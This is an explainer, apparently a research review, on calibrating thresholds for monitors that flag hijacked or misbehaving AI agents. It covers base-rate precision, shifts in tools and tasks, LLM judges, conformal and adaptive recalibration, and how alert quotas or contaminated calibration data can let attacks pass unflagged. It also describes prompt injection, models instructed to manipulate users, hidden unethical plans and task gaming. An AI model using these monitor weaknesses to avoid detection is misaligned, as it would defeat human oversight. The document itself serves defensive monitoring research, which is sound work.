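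The simplest detector is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of a session. One version uses ten features of the agent's behaviour, such as how many steps it took and how many different tools it used. A combined version also counts how often the agent called each tool. A small neural network reads the sequence of tool names along with the same ten features. Two more detectors read the full text of each step, one by counting words and the other by converting the text into numbers with a ready-made language encoder. The last detector, AlignmentCheck, is Meta's prompted language-model monitor, which needed no training on either benchmark.

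For the trained detectors, the threshold was the score that 80% of the attacks in the training data reached, and it stayed the same in every test unless stated otherwise. AlignmentCheck used the rule that Meta released with it.

### A good ranking with mostly false alerts

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless session, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. On AgentDrift, the combined logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.879, and at its threshold it caught 77.1% of attacks and flagged 19.2% of harmless sessions. If 2% of sessions contain an attack, 1,000 sessions produce about 15 real alerts and 188 false ones, a precision of 7.6%.

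AUROC doesn't show this because it doesn't depend on the attack rate. It also averages the detection rate over all false alarm rates, most of which are too high to be useful when attacks are rare. False alarm rates below 0.1% can contribute at most 0.001 to the AUROC. Two detectors could therefore have almost the same AUROC even if one caught most attacks at those rates and the other caught none.

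Some of the low precision comes from the choice of threshold. Abbasi and colleagues set it to catch 80% of attacks, whatever the false alarm rate, and a higher threshold would have been more precise. At a 2% attack rate, the combined logistic regression had a precision of 23% averaged over all thresholds. The neural network did better at its own threshold, with a false alarm rate of 4.5% and a precision of 24%. But it caught only 68% of the test attacks, not the intended 80%, even though the test sessions came from the same source as the training data.

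The lowest attack rate in the main tests was 1%, because the test sets were too small for anything lower. At one attack in 1,000 sessions, the combined logistic regression would have a precision of 0.4%. At the running example's rate of one in 100,000, about one in 25,000 of its alerts would be for a real attack. With the running example's costs, a monitor is worth using at that rate only if its detection rate is more than ten times its false alarm rate. The logistic regression's ratio is four, so the operator would do better to ignore it. The neural network's ratio is 15, which is above the threshold.

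The word-counting detector raised no false alarms on the 825 harmless test sessions. But this is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 0.4%, which would mean 4,000 false alerts a month in the running example. If one session in 100,000 were an attack, the detector's precision could be as low as 0.2%.

### Harmless sessions that resemble attacks

A false alarm rate is an average over many kinds of harmless work. The combined logistic regression flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions but 38.7% of hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. The 7.6% figure is for the benchmark's own mix, in which 27% of the harmless test sessions were hard negatives, a share that was not chosen to match a real workplace.

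When most alerts are false, tripling the false alarm rate reduces precision by about as much as dividing the attack rate by three. A higher false alarm rate can also change which threshold is best. Suppose the operator in the running example moves its agents to work that triples the false alarm rate at all three thresholds, while the detection rates and the attack rate of 10⁻⁵ stay the same. Lowering the threshold from C to B now gains about 7 points of detection for each extra point of false alarms, instead of 22. That is below the required 10, so C replaces B as the best threshold. An operator therefore has to measure the false alarm rate on its own sessions, because a benchmark or another company's agents will usually have a different mix of work.

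When an agent ignores planted instructions, it does no harm, so an alert on that session is a false alarm by the definition used here, although a security team might want to know about the attempt. AgentDojo had 4,987 such sessions, more than twice the number of successful hijacks. AlignmentCheck flagged 21% of them when it ran on Llama 3.3, an open model, and 6% on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. If agents get better at resisting planted instructions, these sessions will make up a growing share of the alerts that look like attacks, and the operator has to decide in advance how to count them.

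### Unfamiliar tools

Operators regularly give their agents new tools. To see how this affects a threshold, Abbasi and colleagues hid more and more of the tool names in the AgentDrift test sessions from the detectors, leaving everything else unchanged. With all the names hidden, the false alarm rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7% for the combined logistic regression and from 4.5% to 73.7% for the neural network.

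The cause is an input that was rare or absent in training. The logistic regression counts calls to the tools in its training data, so if every tool in a session is new, all the counts are zero, which almost never happened in training. The learned weights for those counts then add the same amount to every such session's score. In tests on new fields of work, that amount multiplied the detector's estimate of the odds of an attack by between five and seven. The neural network has a single code for any unknown tool, but its training data contained no unknown tools, so it never learned how to score that code. In new fields, the scores of harmless sessions rose by an average of 6.5 on the network's logarithmic scale, which is equivalent to multiplying the odds by almost 700.

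Adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, even though a fixed threshold can go from flagging almost nothing to flagging almost everything. In these tests, the rankings also got worse. The neural network had the highest AUROC of the three detectors that don't read the text, 0.936, when all tool names were visible. When all names were hidden, its AUROC fell to 0.674, the lowest of the three, while the simple logistic regression on behaviour alone stayed at 0.830. The combined logistic regression lost its advantage over the simple one when about half of the tool calls used hidden names.

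Abbasi and colleagues fixed this particular fault simply by retraining the neural network with a random 20% of the tool names replaced by the code for an unknown tool. Its false alarm rate then stayed between 5.3% and 7.0% however many names they hid, and it ranked ordinary sessions as well as before.

Thresholds also failed for the detector that uses a language encoder, although it can process new tool names. When Abbasi and colleagues trained it on four of the five fields and tested it on the fifth, its false alarm rate rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6% in medicine, coding and web tasks. In the other two fields the threshold was too high, and the detector caught only 34.5% of attacks in banking and 62.0% in email. An operator could not have known beforehand whether the threshold would be too low or too high. The simplest detector, which uses ten behavioural features, was the most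 stable, and its threshold carried over to four of the five new fields.

Other experiments have found similar failures in monitors that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. In one test on AgentDojo, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) set the threshold at about the fifth-highest of 100 scores from harmless cases. That should have given a false alarm rate of about 5%, and with 95% confidence no more than 8.9%. The monitor flagged 14 of 75 other harmless cases, or 18.7%. If the two sets of cases had been alike, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%.

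*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests such a monitor on agents that leak data. With a strict threshold set on whole sessions instead of single tool calls, the monitor caught only 26% of the leaking sessions by the time of the first leak. The threshold also had to be set on sessions outside the training data, because one set on the training sessions did not transfer. This is probably because training had fitted the monitor to those sessions, which made its scores on them a poor guide to its scores on new ones.

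### Resetting the threshold without labels

An operator whose monitor flags two thirds of all sessions can raise the threshold until the number of alerts is back to normal. This requires no labels, because the alert rate almost equals the false alarm rate when attacks are rare. Abbasi and colleagues tried this with 200 unlabelled sessions from each new field. For the combined logistic regression, the average false alarm rate fell from 50–72% to 22–31%, which is still higher than the original 19%.

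The reset caused the neural network to miss most attacks. At a 2% attack rate, it caught only 12% to 27% of them. It ranked sessions poorly in the new fields, with AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.74, and moving a threshold can't improve the ranking. In the original tests, the network flagged about 58 sessions in 1,000 at that attack rate. If it can flag only about that many in a new field, where many harmless sessions score above real attacks, those harmless sessions use up most of the alerts. Before the reset, the operator would at least have noticed the many false alarms. Afterwards, the alert count looks normal, so the operator can't tell from it that the monitor is missing most attacks.

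Abbasi and colleagues added the calculation at a 2% attack rate after seeing related results, so it deserves less weight than a test planned in advance. A sample of 200 is also too small for a selective threshold. The lowest nonzero alert rate it can represent is one in 200, five times the false alarm rate of threshold C.

### From one benchmark to another

The detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance on AgentDojo, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The combined logistic regression flagged 22.4% of the harmless sessions and 22.5% of the hijacked ones. When Abbasi and colleagues trained the same types of detector on some AgentDojo tasks and tested them on others, the AUROCs ranged from 0.74 to 0.996, so at least some of these detectors could learn to detect hijacks in AgentDojo. The two benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and definition of a hijack, and the experiment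 can't separate the effects of these differences.

The word-counting detector was nearly perfect within each benchmark but had an AUROC of 0.52 across them. It had mostly learned artifacts of how researchers produced the data. In AgentDrift, for example, the text "2026" appears in 74% of ordinary training sessions but in fewer than 5% of hijacked ones. In AgentDojo, five fixed attack phrases, which a real attacker would have no reason to use, occur in 99.6% of hijacked sessions and in no harmless ones.

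AlignmentCheck did transfer. On AgentDojo, its AUROC was 0.930 when it ran on Llama 3.3 and 0.934 when it ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5. It reads the user's request and the agent's actions but not the tools' output, so it can't rely on the wording of text planted in that output. Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, which may have inflated these scores somewhat. Of these tests, only those of AlignmentCheck followed a plan that Abbasi and colleagues had fully fixed in advance.

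The released rule still produced mostly false alerts. On Llama 3.3, it flagged 90.0% of hijacked sessions and 17.3% of harmless ones, which gives a precision of 9.6% at a 2% attack rate. The table compares the rule with two trained detectors. The last two columns use the same error rates with the running example's attack rate of 10⁻⁵.

| Detector and benchmark | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate | Real alerts at p = 10⁻⁵ | Detection rate ÷ false alarm rate |
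|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined logistic regression, AgentDrift | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 1 in 25,000 | 4.0 |
| Neural network, AgentDrift | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 1 in 6,600 | 15 |
| AlignmentCheck on Llama 3.3, AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 1 in 26,000 | 3.8 |
| AlignmentCheck on Llama 3.3, AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% | 1 in 19,000 | 5.2 |
| AlignmentCheck on Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% | 1 in 36,000 | 2.8 |
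| AlignmentCheck on Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% | 1 in 4,300 | 23 |

With the running example's costs, the monitor is worth using only in the two rows with a ratio above 10. AlignmentCheck running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the best ratio in the table on AgentDojo and the worst on AgentDrift, where its false alarm rate is eight times higher. An operator that tested it only on AgentDojo would badly underestimate the number of alerts on work like AgentDrift's. The 3.8% false alarm rate on AgentDojo is partly due to the released software treating a missing verdict as a flag. Sonnet declined to give a verdict in 174 cases, and without them the rate would have been 2.8%.

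### Language models as judges

A monitor that answers only yes or no has a built-in threshold that the operator can't change. *Unknown Unknowns* shows how much this threshold varies between models. The researchers instructed two small language models to manipulate users on certain topics, for instance by always promoting Mercedes in answers about cars, and to behave normally otherwise. For each of ten kinds of manipulation, they generated about 400 answers, half of them manipulative, and asked other models to judge them.

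When not told which kind of manipulation to look for, GPT-4.1 missed 20% of the manipulative answers and flagged 19% of the normal ones. OpenAI's o3 missed 52% and flagged only 3%, while Claude Opus 4 missed 2% and flagged 66%. The newer GPT-5.4 missed 27% and flagged 10%. If one answer in 100 were manipulative, these average rates imply that about 4% of GPT-4.1's alerts would be correct, compared with 1.5% of Claude Opus 4's and 14% of o3's, so o3 would have the most precise alerts despite missing the most manipulative answers. Describing the exact kind of manipulation in advance reduced GPT-4.1's misses to 12% and its false alarms to 10%, but an operator can't describe an attack nobody has thought of. All these models are now old, and current ones may judge better.

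Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, which tested 22 models on 3,010 examples, half of them misbehaviour. Models that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation between the two error rates was −0.54). Some models were better than others, but much of the difference between two monitors can come from how readily each one flags an example. The prompt affects this too. When Yang and colleagues required monitors to quote evidence for anything they flagged, the monitors missed fewer safety violations but raised many more false alarms.

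An operator that wants to choose its own threshold therefore needs a graded score. For Llama 3.3, Abbasi and colleagues used the probability the model assigned to the answer "true". For Claude Sonnet 5.5, they counted the flagged steps, but a count allows only a few thresholds.

A judge trained on known kinds of misbehaviour can still miss new ones. Yang and colleagues trained a small model to recognise insecure code, which cut its miss rate from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms. But the trained model missed 86% of cases in which a model had gamed the requirements of a coding task. *Unknown Unknowns* found a similar problem with classifiers trained on fixed examples. One, for example, was trained to recognise excessive caution in answers about pizza and tested on answers about plants. When the topic changed, the classifiers did badly on several of the ten kinds of manipulation, and they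 often flagged normal answers on topics that resembled the training examples.

Errors in the labels limit what any of these tests can measure. In the category of excessive caution, ten judges who knew what to look for flagged between 17% and 29% of the answers labelled normal. When three people checked a sample of 40 answers from that category, their majority verdict contradicted the label on five, so some of the apparent false alarms were probably correct. If one in 100 test cases labelled harmless is mislabelled, even a perfect monitor will seem to have a false alarm rate of 1%. Threshold C requires a rate of one in 1,000, which testers can verify only if far fewer than one in 1,000 of those labels are wrong.

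### The 8% attack rate in PreAct-Bench

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) is unusual in reporting precision at an assumed attack rate instead of at the rate in its test set. GPT-5-mini wrote pairs of step-by-step plans for the same task, one honest and one with a hidden unethical aim. The monitor receives only the steps before the first openly unethical one and has to predict how the plan will end. This is harder than judging a complete session because every step the monitor reads looks defensible.

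The paper calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of the unethical plans and its precision, the share of its alerts that are right, would be at least 70% at an attack rate of 8%. None of the models it tested met both conditions. Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, missed 14% of the plans, but its precision was 35%. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31%.

*PreAct-Bench* presents the 8% figure as the share of user queries to language models that are malicious. It acknowledges in a footnote that this differs from how often models misbehave and is only the closest available proxy. The figure's two sources instead measured how often people typed toxic messages into free chatbots. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) labelled 7.1% of 10,166 messages to a public chatbot demo as toxic. Only 1.75% were attempts to trick the chatbot into breaking its rules.

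*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected about a million conversations from a free, anonymous chatbot service. One automatic classifier flagged 8.12% of users' messages as toxic, another flagged 6.05%, and both flagged only 3.73%. According to the second classifier, almost nine in ten of the toxic messages were sexual. The same classifier flagged just 0.16% of users' messages in a different collection of chatbot conversations. Any "attack rate" based on the 8.12% figure would also depend on the first classifier's alert threshold, which Zhao and colleagues set at 0.1 after some initial experiments.

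Precision could be much lower at attack rates closer to the running example's. The non-reasoning version of Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, had a precision of 89% at the assumed attack rate of 8%, which implies a false alarm rate of about 0.8%. Its precision would be about 9% with one attack in 1,000 sessions, and less than 0.1% with one in 100,000. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms on about 1,000 honest plans, so by the rule of three its false alarm rate could be as high as 0.3%. At one attack in 100,000 sessions, its precision could be anywhere between 0.2% and 100%.

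The assumed attack rate can also change which monitor seems better. *PreAct-Bench* reports that letting models reason before answering lowered their F1 scores on a test set in which half the plans were unethical. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 0.73 to 0.63, but the paper's results for each field imply that reasoning cut its false alarm rate from about 7.6% to 0.8%, while its detection rate fell from 68% to 51%. With the running example's costs and one attack in 100,000 sessions, the operator should ignore the version without reasoning and use the one with it. For the larger Qwen3-30B, reasoning reduced the detection rate from 73% to 48% and hardly changed the false alarm rate, so the version without reasoning would be better at either attack rate.

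## Tests of methods for recalibrating a threshold

Recalibration means resetting a threshold on newer data so that it meets a stated error target again. It is the obvious fix when a change of tools or tasks makes a monitor raise too many or too few alerts, but it is much easier to do for the false alarm rate than for the detection rate. The operator in the running example gets about a million new harmless sessions a month for measuring false alarms, but it has to measure the detection rate on synthetic attacks staged by testers.

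### Three kinds of change

Whether recalibration helps depends on what has changed.

| What changes | Effect at a fixed threshold | Does resetting on new harmless sessions help? |
|---|---|---|
| How often attacks occur | Both error rates stay the same, but precision and the best threshold change | No |
| The mix of harmless tasks | The false alarm rate changes | Yes |
| The form of the attacks | The detection rate changes | No |

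Statisticians call a change only in how often attacks occur "label shift". *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) defines it as a change in the share of each class while the cases within each class look the same as before. A threshold with a false alarm rate of 0.1% then keeps that rate, and the operator has to use the expected-cost rule to decide whether 0.1% is still the right target. When attacks change form, the operator can't learn about the change from harmless sessions and needs new synthetic attacks or real ones it has caught. These changes often happen together. For example, a new email tool alters the harmless work and also gives outsiders a new way to attack.

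Álvarez, Mazuelas and Lozano (2022), in *Minimax Classification under Concept Drift with Multidimensional Adaptation and Performance Guarantees*, built a classifier that tracks each class separately, because one class can change while the other doesn't. But it needs the true label after every prediction, and ten attacks a month would give it almost no data for tracking the attack class. The classifier also calculates an upper bound on its overall error probability, but overall error is a poor measure when attacks are rare.

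### Conformal risk control

The most common way to set a threshold with a guaranteed false alarm rate is conformal risk control. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply it to monitors that score a language model's output step by step and raise an alarm at the first suspicious step. With higher scores meaning more suspicion, the procedure is:

1. Fix the monitor, including its model and prompt.
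2. Collect n harmless sessions that played no part in building the monitor, and give each one the highest score that any of its steps received.
3. For each candidate threshold, count the sessions that reach it. Call this number k.
4. Choose the lowest threshold for which (k+1)/(n+1) is no more than the target false alarm rate.

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next harmless session as a false alarm. If that session is no different from the n calibration sessions, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n+1, so the rule works for any scoring method and any n. A target of 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration sessions, and with exactly 999, none can be a false alarm.

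The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With 999 sessions and a threshold just above the highest score, the average false alarm rate is 0.1%, but there is a 37% chance that the operator's actual rate is higher and a 5% chance that it is above 0.3%. Schirmer and colleagues therefore also test a stricter rule, which computes an upper confidence bound on the false alarm rate at each threshold and requires the bound to meet the target. If no calibration session raises an alarm, the exact binomial bound at 95% confidence requires (1−0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or 2,995 sessions. The two rules allow these numbers of false alarms in the calibration set for a 0.1% target:

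| Harmless sessions | Allowed by the average rule | Allowed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 999 | 0 | no threshold qualifies |
| 2,995 | 1 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 99 | 83 |

With few sessions, the stricter rule keeps the false alarm rate well below the permitted level and so misses some attacks that the average rule would detect. This loss is small with 100,000 sessions, so an operator with plenty of traffic has no reason to use the average rule instead.

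The sessions counted here must be independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* treats ten attempts at the same task as one unit, because counting them separately would make the sample look ten times larger than it is. One of its tests had only 23 independent harmless units, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% target, so the procedure did not set a threshold. The test therefore produced no false alarms, but the paper does not count this as a success.

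Schirmer and colleagues tested both rules on mathematical reasoning and on harmful conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the math problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. A separate model scored each step of the solutions, and a wrong final answer counted as an "attack". The harmful material came from two collections, one of single exchanges and one of longer conversations in which testers tried to get a model to misbehave. Both rules kept false alarms within their targets throughout. Alarms on wrong solutions came about halfway through the solution, earlier than those of a more elaborate method that trains a separate estimator for each step.

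The detection rate depended on the quality of the score. It was close to 100% on the single exchanges, where the scoring model had been trained for that task, and stayed below 80% on the longer conversations, where a general-purpose safety model produced the scores. Those two collections also differ in other ways, so the mathematics data give a cleaner comparison. There, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the separate scoring model with the confidence of the model that wrote the solution, and detection fell from over 90% to around 50% at a false alarm target of about 30%.

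These experiments support the method only under easy conditions. The calibration and test cases came from the same collections, and the lowest target in the results was 5%, fifty times the false alarm rate of threshold C.

The same procedure can limit missed attacks instead if it is calibrated on attacks. A threshold that catches all of 19 staged attacks will miss at most 5% of attacks on average, and one that catches all of 59 gives 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5%. Staging that many attacks is manageable, but the guarantee covers only attacks like the staged ones. The operator also has to choose which error to control. When Schirmer and colleagues set a low limit on missed detections, the false alarm rate was correspondingly high.

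### Meeting a strict target with coarse scores

Guaranteeing a false alarm rate can sharply reduce detection. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) calibrated three email filters on 2,000 legitimate messages, with a target false alarm rate of 1%. Claude Sonnet 4 had a false alarm rate of 4.0% when they chose its threshold on ordinary validation data. Conformal calibration lowered this to 0.8%, but the detection rate fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, false alarms fell from 1.5% to 0.1% and detection from 88.7% to 56.4%.

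GPT-4o lost so much because it gave only ten different scores, so the threshold had to jump past a large block of emails with the same score. Averaging its scores over three randomly varying runs produced 105 different scores and a detection rate of 73.2%, with 0.5% false alarms. At a target false alarm rate of 0.1%, the rate of threshold C, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 4% of the unwanted emails, while a small classifier trained for the task caught 96.8%. Both general-purpose models are old, and newer ones may separate the emails better. But any model that answers with a few round numbers will have the same problem, so an operator that wants a false alarm rate of 0.1% should check how many different scores its monitor produces near the top of the scale.

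### When the calibration data no longer match

Conformal guarantees assume that the calibration sessions and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that if they were shuffled together, nobody could tell from the data which were new. An operator that calibrates in March and gives its agents a browser in April breaks this assumption. Bista and colleagues cite a result that the false alarm rate is then at most the target plus d, where d is the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new harmless sessions. This limit is loose for a strict target. If d is one percentage point, a 0.1% target allows a rate of up to 1.1%, or eleven times as many false alarms.

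In experiments, thresholds calibrated on one source of data have missed their false alarm targets on another by small to large margins. When Bista and colleagues calibrated on legitimate emails from one source and tested on another, the worst false alarm rate for a 1% target was 2.1%. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its rules. They set thresholds for 5% false alarms on 200 curated instruction prompts, then tested the detectors on prompts from real users. One detector's false alarm rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model it was attached to. Chance in a sample of 200 would typically move the rate by only about 1.5 points. Recalibrating on real users' prompts brought false alarms closer to the target, but it also showed that some detectors missed most attacks of certain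 kinds, even where their AUROC was high.

Changing the tasks can have an even larger effect. In a test of filters for agents' replies, *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) chose thresholds at which none of 192 harmless replies raised an alert. By the rule of three, the false alarm rate should have been below about 1.6%. On new kinds of legitimate request with differently formatted sources, the filters flagged 15 of 192 replies (8%) from one model and 69 of 192 (36%) from another. For the first model, raising the threshold had also reduced the target cases caught from 11 of 19 to one.

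### Separate thresholds and weighted data

If only the mix of harmless tasks changes, the simplest remedy is to set a separate threshold for each kind of task. This requires enough harmless sessions of each kind. Each threshold then has its own guarantee, which holds however the mix changes, as long as the work within each kind stays the same. A single overall threshold can hide large differences between kinds of task. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, one monitor raised two false alarms on 75 harmless cases, both among the 14 cases that used Slack.

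Rare tasks are an obstacle because a task with 100 sessions a month would take two and a half years to supply 2,995 sessions, and the work would probably have changed by then. Equal false alarm rates across tasks also do not minimize expected cost, which requires an equal slope on each task's ROC curve. Tasks where harmless work often looks suspicious will have high thresholds, which makes them good places for an attacker to hide.

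Weighted conformal methods keep one threshold but adjust the old calibration data to resemble the new data. Suppose coding grows from 10% to 40% of an operator's sessions. Each old coding session then gets a weight of 4 and every other session a weight of 2/3, and the operator sets the threshold on the weighted data. The operator needs a description of the new sessions but no new labels. Weighting reduces the effective sample size, which by a standard formula is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here 3,000 old sessions count as about 1,500, too few for a 0.1% target at 95% confidence. If the new sessions use a tool that never occurs in the old data, weighting can't correct for the difference.

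Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, proved that weighted conformal prediction keeps its guarantee if the weights are right and the relation between a case and its label has not changed. They tested it on predicting the noise of aircraft wing sections, using intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. After a shift, the intervals did so 82.2% of the time without weighting and 90.8% with it. They had created the shift themselves, so they knew the correct weights.

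An operator has to estimate the weights, and Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found that the usual estimate can fail without warning. The usual method trains a simple classifier to tell old cases from new ones and turns its outputs into weights. For three of four safety classifiers, each case was described by so many numbers that the simple classifier could separate old from new perfectly. Every old case then got the same minimum weight, which is equivalent to no weighting. Compressing the descriptions to 32 numbers helped. For one kind of shift, the share of cases for which the method's answer included the true label rose from 55.5% to 88.5% with one safety classifier and from 69.0% to 89.5% with another, against a target of 90%.

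This is only weak evidence about what happens when the mix of harmless work changes, because all of Leong's old cases were harmless and all the new ones were harmful. It does suggest that an operator should weight by a few broad categories, as in the coding example, so that it can check whether the weights make sense.

### Adjusting the threshold after every session

Another approach makes no assumption about how the data change. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced, corrects the threshold after each outcome. Applied to false alarms, it keeps a working rate a and puts the threshold at the score that a share a of past harmless sessions exceed. After each harmless session, it updates

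new a = a + γ × (target − error)

where the error is 1 if the session raised a false alarm and 0 if it did not, and γ is a step size. A false alarm therefore raises the threshold, and a quiet session lowers it slightly. Gibbs and Candès proved that after T sessions the actual error rate differs from the target by no more than about 1/(γT), whatever happens to the data. In their tests on share prices, with a target error rate of 10%, the method stayed near its target through the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed rule did not.

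The guarantee is for the average over the whole stream, which *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes as weaker than the usual one. The difference is serious for a monitor that should rarely alert. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of γ = 0.005. With a target of 0.001, a single false alarm would lower the working rate from 0.001 to about −0.004. A negative rate means no alerts, and each quiet session restores only 0.000005, so the monitor would be switched off for the next 800 harmless sessions. It would miss any attack in that gap, even though its long-run false alarm rate would be correct. A step size a hundred times smaller avoids the gaps, but the operator would need 20 million harmless sessions, or 20 months, before the guarantee limited the error in the false alarm rate to 0.1 percentage points.

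To control false alarms with this method, the operator needs people to check every alert, which they may already be doing. A session without an alert can't be a false alarm, and the few such sessions that are missed attacks barely affect the calculation. To control missed attacks in the same way, the operator would need to know whether sessions that nobody reviewed were attacks.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves a limit on one-sided feedback in a related problem, where a system learns whether an output was wrong only if it released that output. If conditions can change arbitrarily, no method with this feedback can guarantee the error rate while still releasing anything. In tests that moved thresholds between datasets, ordinary conformal risk control and the adaptive method each exceeded the target error rate in 14 of 16 cases. A method that received feedback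 on every output, and withheld outputs when it could not certify the error rate, never exceeded the target. Alert reviewers also get one-sided feedback, but they see only the sessions that the monitor flagged, not the ones it let through.

In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) designed a method that learns only from cases it picks at random for labelling. They tested it on a classifier that sorts prompts into one safe and 13 harmful categories and returns a set of possible categories for each prompt. When users disguised their requests, the classifier's accuracy fell from 79% to 59%. With labels for about 5% of the prompts, the method included the right category as often as adaptive conformal inference, which used every label, and its sets were only slightly larger.

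For a million sessions, the method's formula requires about 10,000 random reviews. With 32 candidate thresholds, the method then guarantees that the share of correct sets is at most about 4.7 percentage points below the chosen level. That margin may be good enough for sorting prompts, but it is far too loose for a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The guarantee also assumes the stream of cases is fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover an attacker who watches the threshold and reacts.

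### How an alert quota can hide attacks

Some operators skip statistical calibration and have software reset the threshold continually so that the number of alerts stays constant. This is nearly the same as holding the false alarm rate constant while attacks are rare, but if attacks become common, keeping the number of alerts fixed can leave some of them unflagged.

At threshold C, the monitor raises about 1,000 alerts per million sessions. If 2,000 attacks arrive in one month and the threshold stays at C, the monitor catches 1,200 of them and raises about 1,000 false alerts, for a total of about 2,200. Chance normally moves the total by only about 30, so the operator will see at once that something has changed.

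If the software holds the total at 1,000 alerts, the count gives no information about the attack rate. The threshold rises, and the monitor catches at most 1,000 attacks, which would require every alert to be real. If the ROC curve has the usual bowed shape, the monitor catches at least about 550 attacks, the number left if real and false alerts shrink in proportion. The reset therefore misses between 200 and 650 attacks that C would have caught. At 10,000 units each, the loss is 2 to 6.5 million units, while people have 1,200 fewer alerts to read. The reset also moves the threshold in the wrong direction, because under the expected-cost rule people should review every session at this attack rate.

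Reviewers could still find the attacks by reading the alerts, since more than half would now be real instead of one in 170. If they read the alerts promptly and recognise the attacks, the operator would not be misled for long. The danger is greatest where alerts wait in a backlog, or where managers track the number of alerts but not what reviewers find in them.

The operator can protect itself by keeping the old threshold, C, as a fixed reference. Counting the sessions that would have reached C takes no extra scoring, because the monitor has already scored them. A rise in that count could come from more attacks or from a change in harmless work, and the count alone doesn't show which (this is also why it gives a poor estimate of p). The operator can find out by reviewing a few of those alerts. With 2,000 attacks, ten randomly chosen alerts at C would almost certainly include an attack. With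 200 attacks, the count would rise only to about 1,120, and the operator would have to read 30 alerts for a 97% chance of finding one.

Leong tested a more general version of the frozen reference, comparing the distribution of recent scores with a fixed sample. In simulations, a standard test on the latest 100 scores usually raised an alarm only when about 20% of the stream had changed. A method that accumulates small deviations needed only a 4% change, but took about 930 cases to raise an alarm. The 2,000 attacks in the example are 0.2% of sessions. A month's count of sessions above a high threshold is much more sensitive to them than either test, because few harmless sessions score that high. Frozen references can also become outdated. On harmless prompts from several sources, Leong's test raised 5.4 times as many false alarms until it was recalibrated on similar traffic. An alarm based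 on a frozen reference should therefore prompt someone to investigate, and the operator will have to renew the reference from time to time.

Anyone who resets a threshold should record the old and new thresholds, the data behind the change, and the detection rate at both thresholds on a fixed set of synthetic attacks. Such a record would have revealed the drop in detection when Abbasi and colleagues reset a neural network's threshold using 200 unlabelled sessions and the network began to miss most attacks. It also shows when many small increases in the threshold have added up to a large one.

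### Attacks in data labelled harmless

The same problem arises in conformal calibration if some of the "harmless" sessions are undetected attacks. The effect depends on how many of those attacks reach the threshold relative to the number of false alarms the target permits. At p = 10⁻⁵, a million sessions contain about six attacks that reach C, against 1,000 permitted false alarms, so the threshold hardly moves. In the month with 2,000 attacks, 1,200 reach C and use up the entire allowance. Stricter thresholds are more easily contaminated. In the same month, 1,600 attacks would reach threshold B, but they would take up only 16% of its 10,000 permitted false alarms.

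Cleaning the data by removing every session that raised an alert also removes the highest-scoring harmless sessions. Suppose the operator is using C, which has a 0.1% false alarm rate, and recalibrates for the same rate on the sessions that scored below it. The new threshold will flag 0.1% of those sessions as well as everything above C, so the true false alarm rate doubles to about 0.2%. Repeating the procedure next month raises it to about 0.3%. Bista and colleagues warn about this kind of selection bias, since sessions that someone has confirmed as harmless are never a random sample. The operator should instead draw sessions at random, whether or not they raised an alert, and remove only the confirmed attacks.

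A trusted calibration set goes further, with people reading every session in it. Reading 2,995 sessions at twelve an hour takes about 250 hours. In an ordinary month the readers would probably find no attacks. In the month with 2,000 attacks, they would have about six to find, and three or four of those would score above C. The 95% rule allows no false alarms above C, so any of these attacks that the readers missed would count as a false alarm and push the threshold up. After any change to the monitor or its prompt, Bista and colleagues also require freezing the new version, then collecting fresh harmless cases, then scoring them again, and only then setting the threshold.

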